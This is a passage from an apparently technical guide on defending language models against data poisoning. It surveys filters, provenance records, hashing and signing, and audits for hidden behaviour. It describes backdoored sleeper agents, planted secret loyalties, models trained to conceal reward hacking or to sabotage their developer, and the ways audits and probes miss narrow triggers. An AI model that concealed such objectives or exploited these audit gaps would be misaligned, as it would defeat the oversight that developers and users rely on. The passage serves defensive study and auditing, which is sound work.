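In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) developed a way to detect poisoned training examples. They train a model on the suspect data and record its activations for every training example with a given label. They subtract the average, then find the direction in which the activations vary most. An example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. They remove the highest-scoring examples and train a new model on the rest.

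They tested this on small photographs in ten classes of 5,000 images each. Adding 250 poisoned images made the backdoor work on about 90% of test pictures. After the removal step, the error rate on pictures with the trigger was usually within one percentage point of a clean model's.

Their analysis also shows why dilution makes this harder. The method reliably separates the two groups if

(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

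where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At one in a million, they must be about 2,450σ apart. The method may work at shorter distances, because this condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the guarantee is of little use for web-scale data.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) splits the activations for each label into two clusters. Clean data tends to split roughly in half, while poisoned data leaves one cluster much smaller. In almost all tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of poisoned examples landed in a different cluster from the clean ones.

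Both methods need labels to decide which examples to compare, and pretraining text has none. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of computer code, but the procedure still handles each label separately. A developer could group web pages by topic instead, but splitting a large group in two would probably separate prose from code, or English from French, rather than isolate a few hundred poisoned pages.

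The methods also require too much computation for pretraining. The developer has to train a model on the poisoned data, run all the data through it and then train again, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of one training run. A general-purpose model could supply the activations with less computation, but it would not have learned the backdoor. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak in the raw images and think that training on the poison amplifies it, so the signal may also be too weak in a general-purpose model's activations. The methods are more practical for a small, labelled fine-tuning set.

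### Tracing an output back to its examples

If a model has already produced something suspicious, a developer can look for the training examples that made it more likely. One method uses the gradient product that helps explain why clean training weakens some backdoors. For a saved copy of the model at each of several points in training, the developer calculates

influence of an example ≈ Σ η × (g_output · g_example)

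where η is the learning rate at that point and the two g terms are the gradients for the suspicious output and for the training example. A large positive total means that training on the example pushed the model toward the output.

Tracing a bad output back to the training data can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Tran and colleagues note that such methods don't directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on ordinary test examples. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about methods that measure how each training example affects performance, because the developer has no inputs with the trigger. Tracing becomes useful after an auditor or user has found the bad output, and one traced example may then lead to others from the same supplier. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) addresses the related problem of tracing a loss of safety back to the training data.

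Calculating a gradient for every example takes about as much computation as one training run, and this has to be repeated for each saved copy of the model. Storage is also a problem, because an uncompressed gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model contains 7 billion numbers. TRAK, a widely used tracing method, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list. With web-scale data, a developer would probably first search for documents that resemble the suspicious output, then calculate influence only for those.

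### Traits carried by unrelated text

A filter based on the content of the data can work only if poisoned examples look different from clean ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case where they apparently don't, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers gave one model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded anything that was not a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's.

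The effect depends heavily on both models starting from the same base. Cloud and colleagues proved that if they do, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the shared base matters because a fondness for cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and only a student with similar internal structures will link those changes to cats.

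Later work shows that the teacher and student don't need to share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small teacher and student models had in common. When both started from the same model, 97% of the students named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 percentage points. Transfer between different architectures was similarly weak.

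Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In one of their tests, a student named wolves in 50% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without it, close to the 9% before training. In their experiments, the effect also disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training, though in a much smaller model. Scrambling the numbers may not remove the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that scrambling largely destroyed the effect, but when Tang and colleagues kept only the overall frequency of each number, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in one model family and between 5% and 36% in another.

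Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and they don't show that a complex loyalty could spread this way. But a developer who uses one version of its model to write training data for another creates the conditions in which the effect is strongest. Filtering the text offers little protection in that case, so the developer has to control which models write the data and record which model wrote what.

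The developer can also test the model that wrote the data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task. They then compare the resulting changes in the weights. For any direction v in which the weights could move, they define

inconsistency = variance of movement along v / (average movement along v)²

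Skills should have high inconsistency, because coding and dialogue datasets teach different things, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should have low inconsistency. Egan and colleagues estimate the most consistent direction, exaggerate it in the model and read what the model writes. In their tests, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. Nobody has to guess the trait beforehand, but the method always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether it represents a trait or a skill common to all the tasks.

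Draganov and colleagues' attack is a harder case because it also works between different model families. They tested eleven data-level defences, including some designed with full knowledge of the attack, and none reliably stopped it.

### Match the filter to the poison, then test it

| Filter | Should catch | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklists and topic classifiers | Text on a subject the developer can name | Text on any other subject |
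| Tests for odd text | Gibberish and invented trigger words | Ordinary prose and common triggers |
| Language-model monitor | Openly harmful answers and known attacks | Examples that each look harmless |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | A backdoor in a small, labelled dataset | A few hundred documents in a web crawl |
| Tracing by influence | The source of a bad output that someone has found | A backdoor that nobody has triggered |

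The developer can measure a filter's recall by planting known poisoned examples in the data. These examples should cover several kinds of poison, such as odd triggers, ordinary triggers, false claims in plain prose and openly harmful answers, all with harmless payloads where possible. Somebody outside the filtering team should write them, so that the team doesn't tune the filter to them. The examples should enter at the same point as real data and pass through every later step. The developer also needs a private list of them, to count those the filter missed and delete them before training.

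The number of planted examples limits how high a recall the test can establish. By the 3/n rule given earlier for tests of safety training, the filter must catch all of about 30 examples of each kind to show that recall is at least 90%, and all of about 300 to show that it is at least 99%.

The developer should measure the false-alarm rate separately, on ordinary data. O'Brien and colleagues found that 44% to 58% of the test documents their blocklist flagged were on the dangerous subject. But more than a third of all the test documents were on that subject. In a web crawl, where the subject is much rarer, far fewer of the flagged documents would be on it. Once the developer has estimated the poison rate, the formula for the worked example gives a more realistic figure.

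A filter can have high recall on one kind of poison and low recall on another. The word-frequency test and the language-model monitor that Draganov and colleagues used both caught every example in a conventional backdoor dataset. On the researchers' own attack, neither flagged more than 6% of the examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean text. When estimating how much poison might get through, the developer should use the lowest recall for any kind of poison rather than an average across all the planted examples, because the attacker can choose which kind to send.

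## Record where data came from and protect it from tampering

Filters check an example's contents, so they can miss poisoned data that looks ordinary. Developers therefore also need a record of how each example reached the training set.

Such a record can help to establish who supplied the data, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether the developer trained the model on it. Each point needs its own evidence. A contractor's name on a file doesn't rule out a later edit by somebody else, and proof that the file is unaltered doesn't show that the training program read it.

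### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same code, and changing a single character gives a very different one. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a code of 64 characters however large the file is. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose a file contains only the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Its SHA-256 hash begins with d7a8fbb3, and the developer records the whole hash when the file arrives. Later, someone adds a full stop. Before training starts, a program recalculates the hash, gets one that begins with ef537f25, and stops because the two don't match. The same check would detect a single reversed label in a million preference pairs. It can't distinguish an attack from an innocent correction, so a person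 has to find out who made the change and why.

One hash for a whole dataset reveals only that something in it has changed. If the developer hashes each document separately, it can tell which documents changed. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for a billion documents would take up 32 gigabytes, which is small compared to the text itself.

Hashes don't protect a file if an attacker can replace both the file and its recorded hash. Digital signatures solve this. The supplier has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one private while publishing the other. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. An attacker who changes the file can calculate its new hash but can't sign it without the private key.

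*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends signing the original data and having whoever revises it sign the new version. This applies to pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data.

Developers can also sign checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that they save during and after training. According to tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), a project to standardise model signing reached version 1.0 in April 2025, with a specification backed by Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

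### Data that changes before it arrives

A hash can reveal only changes made after someone calculates it. For lists of images on the web, Carlini and colleagues proposed that the maintainer publish a hash of each picture next to its address. Users can then discard any picture that no longer matches its hash, so an attacker gains nothing by buying an expired domain and replacing the pictures. Users also lose pictures that the website has merely resized or compressed. A picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it will still pass the check.

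Wikipedia's articles change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in a random order, or holding back new edits until volunteers have had time to review them. Either would make it harder for an attacker to slip in an edit just before an article is copied.

A simple calculation shows how much unpredictable timing could help. Suppose the program might reach an article at any moment in a 15-day period, and volunteers undo a hostile edit after ten minutes. The chance of copying the edit is

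10 / (15 × 24 × 60) = 0.046%

Poisoning 250 articles would then take about 540,000 edits, compared with the earlier estimate of about 3,850 well-timed ones. But a subtle edit that stays up for a week would be copied almost half the time. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that these methods rely on people who can recognise a malicious edit.

### Log each step and limit who can change the data

Once the data arrives, the developer extracts the text, filters it, removes duplicates and sometimes has a language model rewrite it. Each step produces new files with new hashes. To link each step's output to its input, the developer can log both hashes, along with the program's version and settings. An auditor can later repeat an ordinary filtering step and check that the output has the same hash. Repeating a rewrite would probably produce different words, so the developer has to keep the original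 text and record which model rewrote it.

The log needs protection too. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only database, to which people can add entries but not alter old ones. One way to make alterations visible is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes entry 40, h₄₀ and every later hash will change. An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the developer should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the team. The agencies also advise developers to verify the database before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database.

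Most employees don't need to be able to change a finished dataset, so they shouldn't have permission to. The same limits should apply to the filters, because an insider who lowers a threshold can let poisoned examples through without changing the data. The log of where data came from also lets the developer cap how much any one supplier contributes. Under a cap of 40 examples per supplier, an attacker would need three suppliers, or one person with three accounts, to provide the 90 poisoned SFT examples that Sanderson and colleagues used.

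With two-person approval, the system accepts a change only after two authorised people have signed it, so a lone insider has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Deceiving a colleague may be easy if the change is large. Reading an SFT set of 144,000 examples at one minute each would take 2,400 hours, so the second person will realistically look at a sample and a summary of what changed.

The rule should work better for small changes, such as a new filter setting. It could also help stop an insider from swapping the approved model for another. The person who proposes a change shouldn't choose who approves it, and executives shouldn't be exempt.

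### Check that the model was trained on the recorded data

The developer's training program can check the hash of each file it loads, but an outside auditor has no particular reason to trust that program. With a proof of training data, the developer can give the auditor better evidence.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records the examples used between them, their order, and the training settings. It also gives the auditor hashes of these records and checkpoints, so the auditor can detect later changes. The auditor picks some intervals between checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

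Repeating every interval would take as much computation as the original run, so the auditor might repeat only five of 100. If 20 of the 100 contained unrecorded data, the auditor would have about a 67% chance of picking at least one of them, by the same formula as for Pass@k. If only one did, the chance would be 5%.

An attacker can make the poison more efficient by spreading it thinly, but it would then affect nearly every interval, so the auditor could hardly avoid choosing an affected one. However, the four batches of pure poison that were enough for Pythia could easily fit into a single interval.

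The auditor might also repeat the right interval and miss the poisoning. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so two runs on the same data can end with slightly different weights. The auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a few poisoned examples might change the weights by no more than that. The checkpoints will also match if the poison is in the recorded data, because repeating the training will reproduce its effects.

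### Models and datasets from other people

Many developers start with a model or dataset that someone else published. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, describes attacks on the post-training supply chain of coding agents. Poisoned datasets or checkpoints can each lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

Downloaded datasets and checkpoints need different defences. A developer can read a dataset, filter it and keep it for later investigation, while a checkpoint provides only the weights and whatever the publisher discloses about how it trained them. Signatures can establish which publisher released the checkpoint, but the developer still has to decide whether to trust that publisher's data and security.

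An attacker with access to a checkpoint may not need any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a neural network, can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Such an edit would leave no trace in even a complete log of the training data, but the developer could detect it by comparing the checkpoint's hash with one calculated before the attack.

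Poisoning a model by ordinary fine-tuning is also cheap. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, this way. It took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Paxton-Fear lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

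ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated digest of press coverage, reports that ten malicious examples produced a model that executed code remotely. Ten is surprisingly few for such an attack. Sun and colleagues also used ten, but for a much simpler payload, and Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 to make an agent steal credentials reliably. A payload that works occasionally would need fewer examples than one that works in 90% of tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

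In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes using a LoRA adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different architectures, so the basic result doesn't depend on one model. The backdoor was meant to activate only when the model worked on certain software, and the models behaved normally otherwise. The harder part of a real attack is probably persuading people to use the altered model.

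Sources disagree about how well signatures and hashes protect users of open models. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering in a model's weights, and calls for provenance standards and independent auditors. It also notes that, as of July 2026, there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a hostile fine-tune has a different hash from the official file, so it can't affect users who accept only that file.

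The reply is correct about altered copies, but checking the hash doesn't help if the original developer's training data was poisoned, because then the official file has the backdoor and its hash matches. For that case, flyingpenguin suggests independently retraining the model from recorded data, which is possible only when both the weights and the data are open. This would be stronger evidence than repeating a few intervals. But an outsider would have to pay for an entire training run, and anyone who used the same poisoned data would probably plant the backdoor again.

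Protecting training data also does not stop attacks hidden elsewhere in a model's files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The danger came from other parts of the model files, including the template that formats each conversation, not from poisoned training.

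One account uploaded two models with hidden malware, then on 26 November added the instructions that activated it. A user who had recorded the earlier hash would have noticed the update, but the first version already contained the malware. Signatures wouldn't have exposed it either, since the account's owner could have signed both versions. Users are safer if they decide in advance which publishers to trust and reject models from everyone else, even those with valid signatures.

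### Official guidance and law

The NSA and its partners wrote their non-binding advice mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. Its measures against tampering are sound and would expose many later changes to a dataset, but its advice on poison already in the data is weaker. If there are only a few poisoned examples, the agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this would do little against a backdoor with a distinctive trigger.

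The agencies concede that web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. They propose relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This could work for images, but it suits text less well because most honest writing appears in one place, while the Pravda network repeats the same claims many times. Such a rule could remove good pages and keep propaganda.

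The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier could truthfully certify this without checking very carefully. The certificate would be more useful with evidence that the supplier's filters work, which the agencies also recommend providing where possible.

The European Union has a legal requirement. Under Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The obligation has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary has to contain:

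- It covers every training stage, from pretraining to fine-tuning.
- It names the large public datasets and describes the other sources in general terms.
- For scraped text, it lists the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
- For synthetic data, it names the models that wrote the data if they are on the market, and describes them otherwise.

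A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summary was designed mainly to help people enforce their rights, including copyright, and it would seldom expose poison. It doesn't have to identify individual documents or the exact mix of sources, and companies can describe private datasets in general terms if their use isn't publicly known. A small blog with a hostile comment would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains, and a contractor who reversed preference labels wouldn't appear. If someone discovers poison in a well-known dataset, or learns that a model used to write synthetic data was compromised, the summary could still help an outside auditor find other models trained on that data.

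Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models. Enforcement was not due to begin until 2 August 2026.

### When the record is accurate and the data is still poisoned

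A genuine web page can contain a hostile comment. The developer's record will accurately list the page's address, the time of the crawl and a matching hash, but it usually won't identify who wrote the comment. Even the site's owner may know only a username, and much of the text on the web has no username attached.

Knowing the supplier is less reassuring if an attacker has broken into the supplier's systems. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a self-replicating program called Miasma that attacked Microsoft's code repositories on GitHub in June 2026, after a developer opened a contaminated project folder. GitHub is a source of training data. If an attacker adds code through a legitimate employee's account, a model developer who trusts the company's repositories may collect that code, and the record will name the company as the source. If the attacker has also stolen the signing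 key, the signature will be valid.

Good records of where data came from make an investigation much smaller. Suppose an auditor traces a bad output to one example in an SFT set of 144,000, and the records show that its supplier provided 1,440 of the examples. Reading those would take 24 hours at one minute each, compared with 2,400 hours for the whole set. The records can also show whether the same supplier contributed to the preference data or to an earlier model. The supplier is only a suspect at that point, because someone else may have used its account or changed the example before the developer recorded a hash.

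The developer can also use the records to find a checkpoint from before the suspect data entered training. This works well for post-training data if the developer kept the checkpoint and its hash, but it is much less useful for web pages. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, the first will appear on average 0.4% (1/251) of the way through the run, so going back to a checkpoint before it would mean repeating almost all of pretraining.

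## Audit the trained model for hidden behaviour

Poisoned data can get through even when filters and records both work as intended, so the developer also has to examine the finished model. An outside auditor may have access only to that model.

### What an auditor can work with

An auditor who can only converse with a model can question it and act out situations with it. This shows how the model behaves only on the prompts the auditor thinks of.

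An auditor who has the model's weights can run it in ways that many chat services don't allow, such as writing the first words of its answer or having it write the user's side of the conversation. The auditor can also read and alter the model's activations, and use a program to search for triggers.

An auditor with access to the training data can look for the cause of hidden behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. For example, the auditor can check the data with the kind of language-model monitor that flagged some of Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations.

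An auditor who has a clean model, trained in the same way but without the poison, can give both models the same prompts and look for differences. *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, makes this comparison on four standard tests. The backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' scores, but scores on a test of truthfulness moved by up to 10%. They fell in models with a backdoor that suppressed refusals and rose in models with a backdoor that made answers negative. Such a shift is a useful warning, but training a clean copy requires knowing which examples to leave out.

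*ToxScreen* describes a realistic auditor as someone who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model. This fits someone checking a downloaded model, but a developer auditing its own model usually has the training data too.

### Three of four teams found a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested auditing on a model they had trained to have a hidden objective. They asked four teams with different kinds of access to the model to identify the objective.

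The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Marks and colleagues planted it with documents that described the behaviour, and trained the model to conceal it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. The methods in the study included having the model continue plain text and having it write the user's messages, either of which might reveal things it would not say as an assistant. Lamerton and Roger note that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into recognisable concepts, could also recover the objective. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

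This is good evidence that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often audits succeed. In another auditing game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models could not identify which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests.

### An automated auditor and 56 models

People can't play an auditing game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

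The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation, partly because it never used the tool in two thirds of those investigations.

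One behaviour in the collection works like a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so the user's employer is the trigger. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. A model can therefore reveal its trigger by imitating the prompts it was trained on.

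Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations demonstrating it. The hardest group had also been trained more strongly not to disclose the behaviour, but models trained on documents were easier to audit in general. Marks and colleagues used documents too, so their game may have been easier than an audit of a model poisoned with examples.

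These success rates are hard to apply to a real audit, because every model had a hidden behaviour to find and the agent always had to make ten guesses. The study doesn't show how often the agent would flag a clean model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by tossing a coin for each model.

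The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these barely changed averages taken over thousands of conversations. The researcher found these examples by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour, which is a good habit for any auditor.

This was an easy test in one respect, because nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage. One wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The sabotage also appeared during ordinary coding work, which an auditor would naturally test. Hidden behaviour is harder to detect when it has a narrow trigger. Draganov and colleagues found that audits could sometimes detect that a model had been poisoned with their attack, but did worse when the planted preference appeared only after a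 password.

### What the auditor knows about a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor has to know in advance to find a narrow loyalty. Their models encouraged extreme acts on behalf of one politician, and they ran audits at five levels of prior knowledge.

At each level, the researchers used five techniques. They asked the model about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of its private reasoning, had it continue plain text, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They ran ten prompts three times for each technique, giving 150 answers per model at each level. They call these static tests because they wrote the prompts beforehand. The table shows the results for the three main models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

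| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The activating condition, but not the principal | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activating condition | 3.3–6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7–16.7% |

Knowing the condition was no help at level 3, probably because these models refuse to help extremists who support any other politician. An auditor who tries the right condition with the wrong politician's name therefore sees a normal refusal.

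The tests were too small to rule out an occasional success at the first three levels. Each technique had zero detections in 30 answers, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. For all 150 answers together, the limit is about 2%.

The level 4 figures are more encouraging than they look, because each of the three models gave between five and nine revealing answers in 150, and an auditor needs only a few. Recognising those answers is difficult because models often invent hidden objectives when asked leading questions. Lamerton and Roger knew the real loyalty, so they could discard the inventions. Across the whole study, they kept only 71 of the 106 answers that a language model acting as judge had flagged. A real auditor at level 4 would not know the condition and would have to investigate every plausible answer. The models trained on diluted poison would have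 been even harder to audit, since two of them gave one revealing answer each in 150 and the other gave none.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent, to hold longer conversations with the models, 20 at each level. At the first four levels, the trained models were largely indistinguishable from untrained ones. The activation rates of 40% to 50% given earlier come from level 5. At that level, the smallest model looked loyal in 70% of conversations even before its poisoned training, so an auditor could easily have mistaken that clean model for a poisoned one. With only 20 conversations, a measured rate of 40% could reflect a true rate from about 22% to 61%.

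After hand-checking, the static tests produced no false alarms on untrained models. The researchers repeated the tests at level 5 on the 7-billion-parameter model, naming four other politicians. The model gave revealing answers in 18% of 50 tests with the right politician and 4% to 8% with each of the others. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the results suggest whom the model serves but don't prove it.

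### The cost of searching for a loyalty

An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition can try many combinations. With 100 possible principals instead of the 25 assumed earlier, and again 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the search takes

100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 conversations

That is about 95 times as many as in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues. Reading them at one minute each would take a person more than a year and a half of full-time work, so a language model would have to do most of the judging.

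With 10,000 pairs to test, some will look suspicious by chance. Suppose 5% of conversations about the wrong pair seem to show loyalty, roughly the rate in the static tests with other politicians. If the auditor flags a pair only when at least seven of its 20 conversations seem to show loyalty, the whole search should produce about 0.3 false alarms on average. It would still catch 94% of loyalties that appear in half of conversations. But if the background rate is 20%, the same rule would wrongly flag about 870 pairs.

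The auditor can save effort by working in two passes. The first pass would run four conversations for each pair, or 40,000 in total. At the 5% background rate, about 1,850 pairs would show at least one loyal-looking answer. The second pass would test each of those with 20 more conversations, adding another 37,000. The total is about 77,000 conversations, although the first pass would miss 6% of loyalties that appear half the time.

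Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitive even over a moderately broad range of possibilities, and suggest starting with the most plausible threats. The cost probably rules it out for a small outside auditor, but a large developer could afford 200,000 conversations. The list of conditions is a more serious limit. An auditor can draw up a reasonable list of powerful people, but the condition could be almost anything, and more computing won't find one that isn't on the list.

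### Probes that read a model's activations

Auditors who have a model's weights can check for signs that it is about to misbehave. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors had survived safety training.

They used linear probes, which turn a model's activations into a single score. To build one, they gave the model two short texts. Each asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the network, and calculated

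direction = activations for the dangerous answer − activations for the safe answer

score = activations for a new prompt · direction

A high score means that the new prompt puts the model in a state more like the one for the dangerous answer. The probe reads only the prompt, so it gives its score before the model writes anything. Neither of the two texts mentions the trigger or the payload.

MacDiarmid and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. This probe reached 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also worked on models with different triggers, payloads and training methods. It did not separate the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2, which had no backdoor.

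The researchers themselves raise the main objection that planting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually easy to read. The difference between prompts that triggered the backdoor and those that didn't was among the most prominent patterns in the model's activations. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor might show no such pattern.

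This objection matters less for poisoning, where an attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose. But the *Sleeper Agents* models received a lot of backdoor training, and a few hundred poisoned web pages might leave a weaker signal. None of these studies tested a probe on a model poisoned during pretraining.

Another limitation is that a probe can recognise a trigger only when one appears in the prompt. An auditor who never uses the trigger will see only normal scores. Probes therefore seem better suited to monitoring a model in use, where false alarms become important. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

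### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match something recognisable, such as a language or a subject, so an auditor can look for ones that seem out of place.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied the method to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The method's features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers already knew the trigger, so the study helps explain how a backdoor works but doesn't show that an auditor could find an unknown backdoor.

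Evidence that sparse autoencoders help find unknown behaviours is mixed. They could recover the objective in the game by Marks and colleagues, but gave the automated auditor little benefit overall. They did help with models that were sceptical of AI regulation. With one of these models, the auditor succeeded in eight of 16 investigations, up from one, after using features about AI governance to choose its questions. Several other tools did better, and two that needed no access to activations led to success in 15 of 16.

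Sheshadri and colleagues think part of the problem is turning a clue into a hypothesis. When the agent audited a model that cheats at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have made the connection, so the poor results may reflect the agent's limitations as much as those of sparse autoencoders.

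### Trying to reconstruct the trigger

Some methods look for the trigger itself. If they find it, anyone can confirm the backdoor by using it.

Trying every token works only for the simplest triggers. *ToxScreen* added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the list included the trigger by design, so the result shows that an auditor could recognise the trigger after testing it, but doesn't show that they would have thought to test it.

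The search also takes about 3.6 million prompts for each model. Finding a two-token trigger would mean trying 576 million pairs, which would take about 86 billion prompts. Methods that use gradients to avoid trying every candidate did not recover the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

The token list contained many jailbreaks too. In one model that should have refused harmful requests, a typical random token produced compliance 53% of the time. In another, which was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens reversed the label. The researchers filtered out many such false triggers by measuring how strongly the model's safety mechanism responded to small changes in the input. For a candidate c they calculated

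ratio = sensitivity with c / sensitivity without c

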